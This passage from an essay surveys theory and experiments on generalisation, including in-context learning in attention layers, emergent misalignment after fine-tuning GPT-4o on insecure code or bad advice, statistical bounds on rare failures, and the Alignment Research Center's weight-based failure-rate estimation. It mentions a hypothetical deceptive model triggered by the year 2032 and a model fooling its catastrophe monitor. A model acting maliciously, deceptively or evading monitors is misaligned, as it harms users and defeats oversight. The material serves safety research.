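A prompt needs about d pairs because w has d unknown coordinates. The layer needs about d tasks to learn how tasks vary in every dimension, and about d² training prompts because Γ has d² entries. If the prompts are long and each has a new task, the layer's error follows the formula for the minimum-norm solution, with d² in place of d, so it has the same double descent, with a peak at d² prompts when training uses no penalty.

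The number of training tasks determines whether the layer can solve new ones. Lu and colleagues subtracted the error on the training tasks from the error on new tasks. With very many, very long prompts and no noise, the difference is 1 − k/d for k training tasks and d inputs, so it reaches zero at k = d. (Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.) For example, 50 tasks with 100 inputs span only half of the dimensions, so the layer misses half of a new task on average. With shorter prompts, the transition is more gradual. The linear unit's error of 1 − α has the same cause, with examples in place of tasks.

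The best possible predictor for the training tasks would do much worse on new ones. It would treat every prompt as coming from one of the k training tasks, and the number of training tasks it needs to reach a given accuracy on new tasks grows exponentially with d. The attention layer is too simple to store the k tasks, and this restriction helps it generalise.

Training on more tasks doesn't make the layer robust to a change in the inputs. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that found linear attention fragile to such changes, and this fragility follows from the formula for the prediction. If every input in a prompt is twice as large as in training, v is four times as large, and the prediction is four times the right answer.

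Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with 100 inputs agreed with it. Lu and colleagues also trained full transformers on the same problem. The number of training prompts at the error peak grew roughly as d², with fitted exponents between 1.66 and 2.13 across four architectures. The change from recalling tasks to solving new ones also appeared in the one transformer they tested for it, at somewhat fewer than d tasks. Double descent probably doesn't carry over to language models, because the error peak comes from fitting a fixed dataset exactly and developers train language models mostly on fresh text.

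### How varied the training tasks must be

In this model, new tasks come from the same source as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues studied how transformers handle tasks from outside the training range. They trained the transformers on linear tasks with ten inputs and 50 pairs per prompt. Every task was a vector of length 1, and the training tasks all lay within an angle φ of one fixed direction.

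When φ was below about 120°, the transformers solved new tasks inside the training range and did worse outside it. Above 120°, they solved tasks in every direction about equally well, including those almost opposite the centre of the range. With noisy labels the threshold was about 135°. The threshold hardly changed with the number of inputs or the number of layers (two to ten).

This is real extrapolation, but with ten inputs the region left out of training was small. Directions within 120° of a given direction make up 94% of all directions, and directions within 135° make up more than 99%. But the region's small size can't fully explain the result, because the threshold was also about 120° with three inputs, where directions within that angle make up only 75% of the total.

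Ten tasks in general position span all ten dimensions even if they lie within 15° of one another. Spanning the dimensions was therefore not enough to stop transformers this flexible from specialising. Specialising did help on short prompts from the training range, where the specialised transformers beat ordinary least squares because they could rely on what the training tasks had in common.

A predictor that was optimal for the training tasks would never infer a task outside their range, so the transformers could extrapolate only because they were not optimal. Goddard and colleagues leave open which assumption about the tasks would reproduce the transformers' behaviour. They also cite experiments in which transformers trained on varied linear tasks failed when the inputs changed, when the labels followed a different kind of rule, or when the new tasks were perpendicular to all the training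 tasks.

### A narrow dataset with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune language models, training them further on a small dataset for a particular job. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. It did so 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected for interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

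In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with other kinds of data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these datasets caused broad misalignment, but correct answers to the same questions did not. They then kept the total at 6,000 and varied the share of bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500) or 75% of the code answers (4,500) were bad. Fewer bad answers might be enough without the correct ones, which probably counteract the effect.

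Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, using each example once, and saved copies during training. They compared each copy with a model trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last copy that did not differ significantly from the secure-code model had been trained on between about 1,000 and 4,600 examples. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. Further examples therefore added little to the skill and made behaviour outside that task worse.

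These counts depend on the training settings. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o with a learning rate of 3% of the default, it kept 97.7% of its performance on the task and showed 76.5% less misalignment. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one dataset in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that fitted the data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

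The result also depends on the model and the dataset. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs on insecure code, and those two had more than 200 billion weights. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the task performance. Part of that result may be ordinary generalisation, because many test questions were about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training data.

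Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found features that correspond to characters in its pretraining text. One of them, a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. They argue that such a character would give bad advice, so fine-tuning on it strengthens the whole character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but synthetic questions and answers based on their content did.

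Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how far each test question lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model behaved worse on questions closer to the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its later behaviour on particular questions. A steerable persona feature and a distance effect could both be real, since steering tests what can cause the behaviour and distance predicts where it appears.

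A single misalignment rate can hide much of this variation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight behaviours separately and finds that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ considerably on these scores. Some examples also contribute more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that models broadly agree on which examples are harmful, but that the most influential examples differ between model families and sizes.

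### What clean tests can rule out

Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model scored zero on their misalignment test. A test on sampled prompts can miss a problem when failures are rare.

Suppose testers run a model on n prompts, drawn independently from the prompts it will receive in use, and see no failures. As with a single classifier chosen before seeing any data, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ if the failure rate is p. Setting the chance to 5% gives

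p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 10,000 clean trials the rate could still be 0.03%, which is 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses, the testers would need three billion clean trials.

The bound holds for a model of any size, provided testers recognise every failure and use fresh prompts after each change to the model. The prompts must be fresh because a developer who corrects the failures and repeats the same test has fitted the model to that test.

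The bound can fail if the prompts change. Suppose a model fails on every prompt of a certain kind, which makes up one in 100,000 test prompts. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them. If that kind later makes up 1% of prompts, the model fails ten million times in a billion uses. When no prompt is more than r times as common in use as in testing, the bound becomes 3r/n. There is no bound for prompts that could never have appeared in testing. A talk summarised in *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Certificates for shifted data require a simple class of models or a known relation between old and new inputs, and a language model in open use usually has neither.

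### Estimating failure rates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center wants to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often it fails. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the possible gain over sampling with a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to find it. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in all.

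Their matching sampling principle is a conjecture that such knowledge is always available. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. The explanation is no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's list of weights, and it need not make sense to a human. In a stronger version, a second algorithm can build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

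The estimate must be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows from the network's structure and does not treat a few tested inputs as representative. Suppose a network has 20 binary inputs, and the explanation suggests only that its average output is zero. If the algorithm tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time, its estimate must be 100 divided by the 1,048,576 possible inputs, or about 0.0001, whereas sampling would give 1. The algorithm may answer 1 only if the explanation includes a reason why the other inputs behave the same way.

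Neyman and colleagues first solved a problem about perceptrons. Given a set of random directions, their algorithm estimates the fraction of all vectors that have a non-negative dot product with every direction. If the directions are training examples and the vectors are weights, this is the fraction of perceptrons that fit the examples. Gardner calculated this fraction for typical data, while the new algorithm estimates it for a particular set of examples.

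The average output of a network with one hidden layer can be easy to calculate. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the units are ReLUs without biases. Each hidden unit's weighted sum is then normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation |w|, the length of its weight vector, so the unit's average output is |w|/√(2π), or about 0.4|w|. The network's exact average is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by its output weight, whether or not the weights come from training.

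A second hidden layer makes this harder, because its weighted sums are not exactly normal and the outputs of the first layer's units are correlated. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track these complications using cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first cumulants are means and covariances, and the higher-order ones are zero for a normal distribution. The algorithm approximates the cumulants layer by layer until it reaches the output.

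Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with random weights, polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, the method can be faster than sampling by a factor of the order of the network's width when the permitted error is small. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, using the same amount of computation, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

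The method's advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. Estimating a small probability p from N samples gives a typical error of about √(p/N). Always guessing zero gives an error of p, which is smaller if p is below 1/N. In one test, Wu and colleagues used as much computation as 5,695 samples would need and estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%.

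These results are still far from covering a trained language model. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares random networks to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects the step from random to trained networks to be much harder. In 2025, Neyman and colleagues reported substantial but unpublished progress on two-layer networks in which gradient descent trains the second layer. That work doesn't cover training the first layer, where the network would learn its features. Hilton's paper still describes trained networks as a key challenge. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also covers only problems without learned weights.

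In early experiments on trained transformers with one to four layers, *Low probability estimation* found that methods that used the weights beat simple sampling but did worse than the best methods that only chose their samples more cleverly. Even very small models can be hard to analyse. The full title of Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* refers to "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters".

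The current methods also need a formula for the distribution of inputs. No such formula exists for the prompts that people write, and an estimate for one distribution may not hold for another. The methods require a program that recognises a catastrophic output as well, and Neyman and colleagues acknowledge that a model smarter than this program could learn to fool it.

### Reasons for and against transfer

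The limits found in small networks are the results most likely to hold for large ones. Training data cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on every training input, however many weights the network has. The insecure code used for fine-tuning fits both "write unsafe code when asked for code" and "harm the user whenever possible", and no number of further coding examples of this kind would rule out the second rule. Which of the two the model learns therefore depends on something other than the fine-tuning data.

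Pretraining appears to be why such small datasets can change a large model, and it is also the main reason to doubt that the sample counts for small networks apply to one. Those counts assume that training starts from random weights. Schreiber and Goldstein use an estimate of 200 billion weights for GPT-4o, so 6,000 examples amount to one for every 33 million weights. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to reduce the misalignment to 0.1%. Neither dataset should have had much effect if training required ten examples per weight.

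The theory of feature learning offers a partial explanation. A one-hidden-layer network can reuse its features for a second task, and a pretrained model may likewise need only a small adjustment along features it already has. If fine-tuning worked like kernel regression with a similarity function fixed by pretraining, we would also expect the finding that behaviour depends on distance in the original model's representation. But that finding is a correlation, which is weak evidence for the kernel explanation, and neither idea lets us predict how many examples are needed.

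Training on broad data could make large models more reliable than small-network theory suggests. A prompt far outside the range of a narrow dataset may be well inside the range of a large collection of text, so answering it requires only ordinary generalisation. Goddard and colleagues' transformers even solved tasks outside their training range once training was varied enough. However, they measure how varied training must be by an angle between linear tasks, and they note that it is less clear how to measure similarity between more general ones. Broad pretraining also did not make TabPFN and TimesFM extrapolate reliably, since their results still depended on the input features and the true rule.

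A model's size can also affect whether a behaviour appears. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on insecure code, the only ones that became misaligned in both runs had at least 200 billion weights. If a small model doesn't become misaligned, that is therefore poor evidence that a larger one won't, even when both are fine-tuned on the same data. Smaller models can become misaligned on other datasets, and Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.
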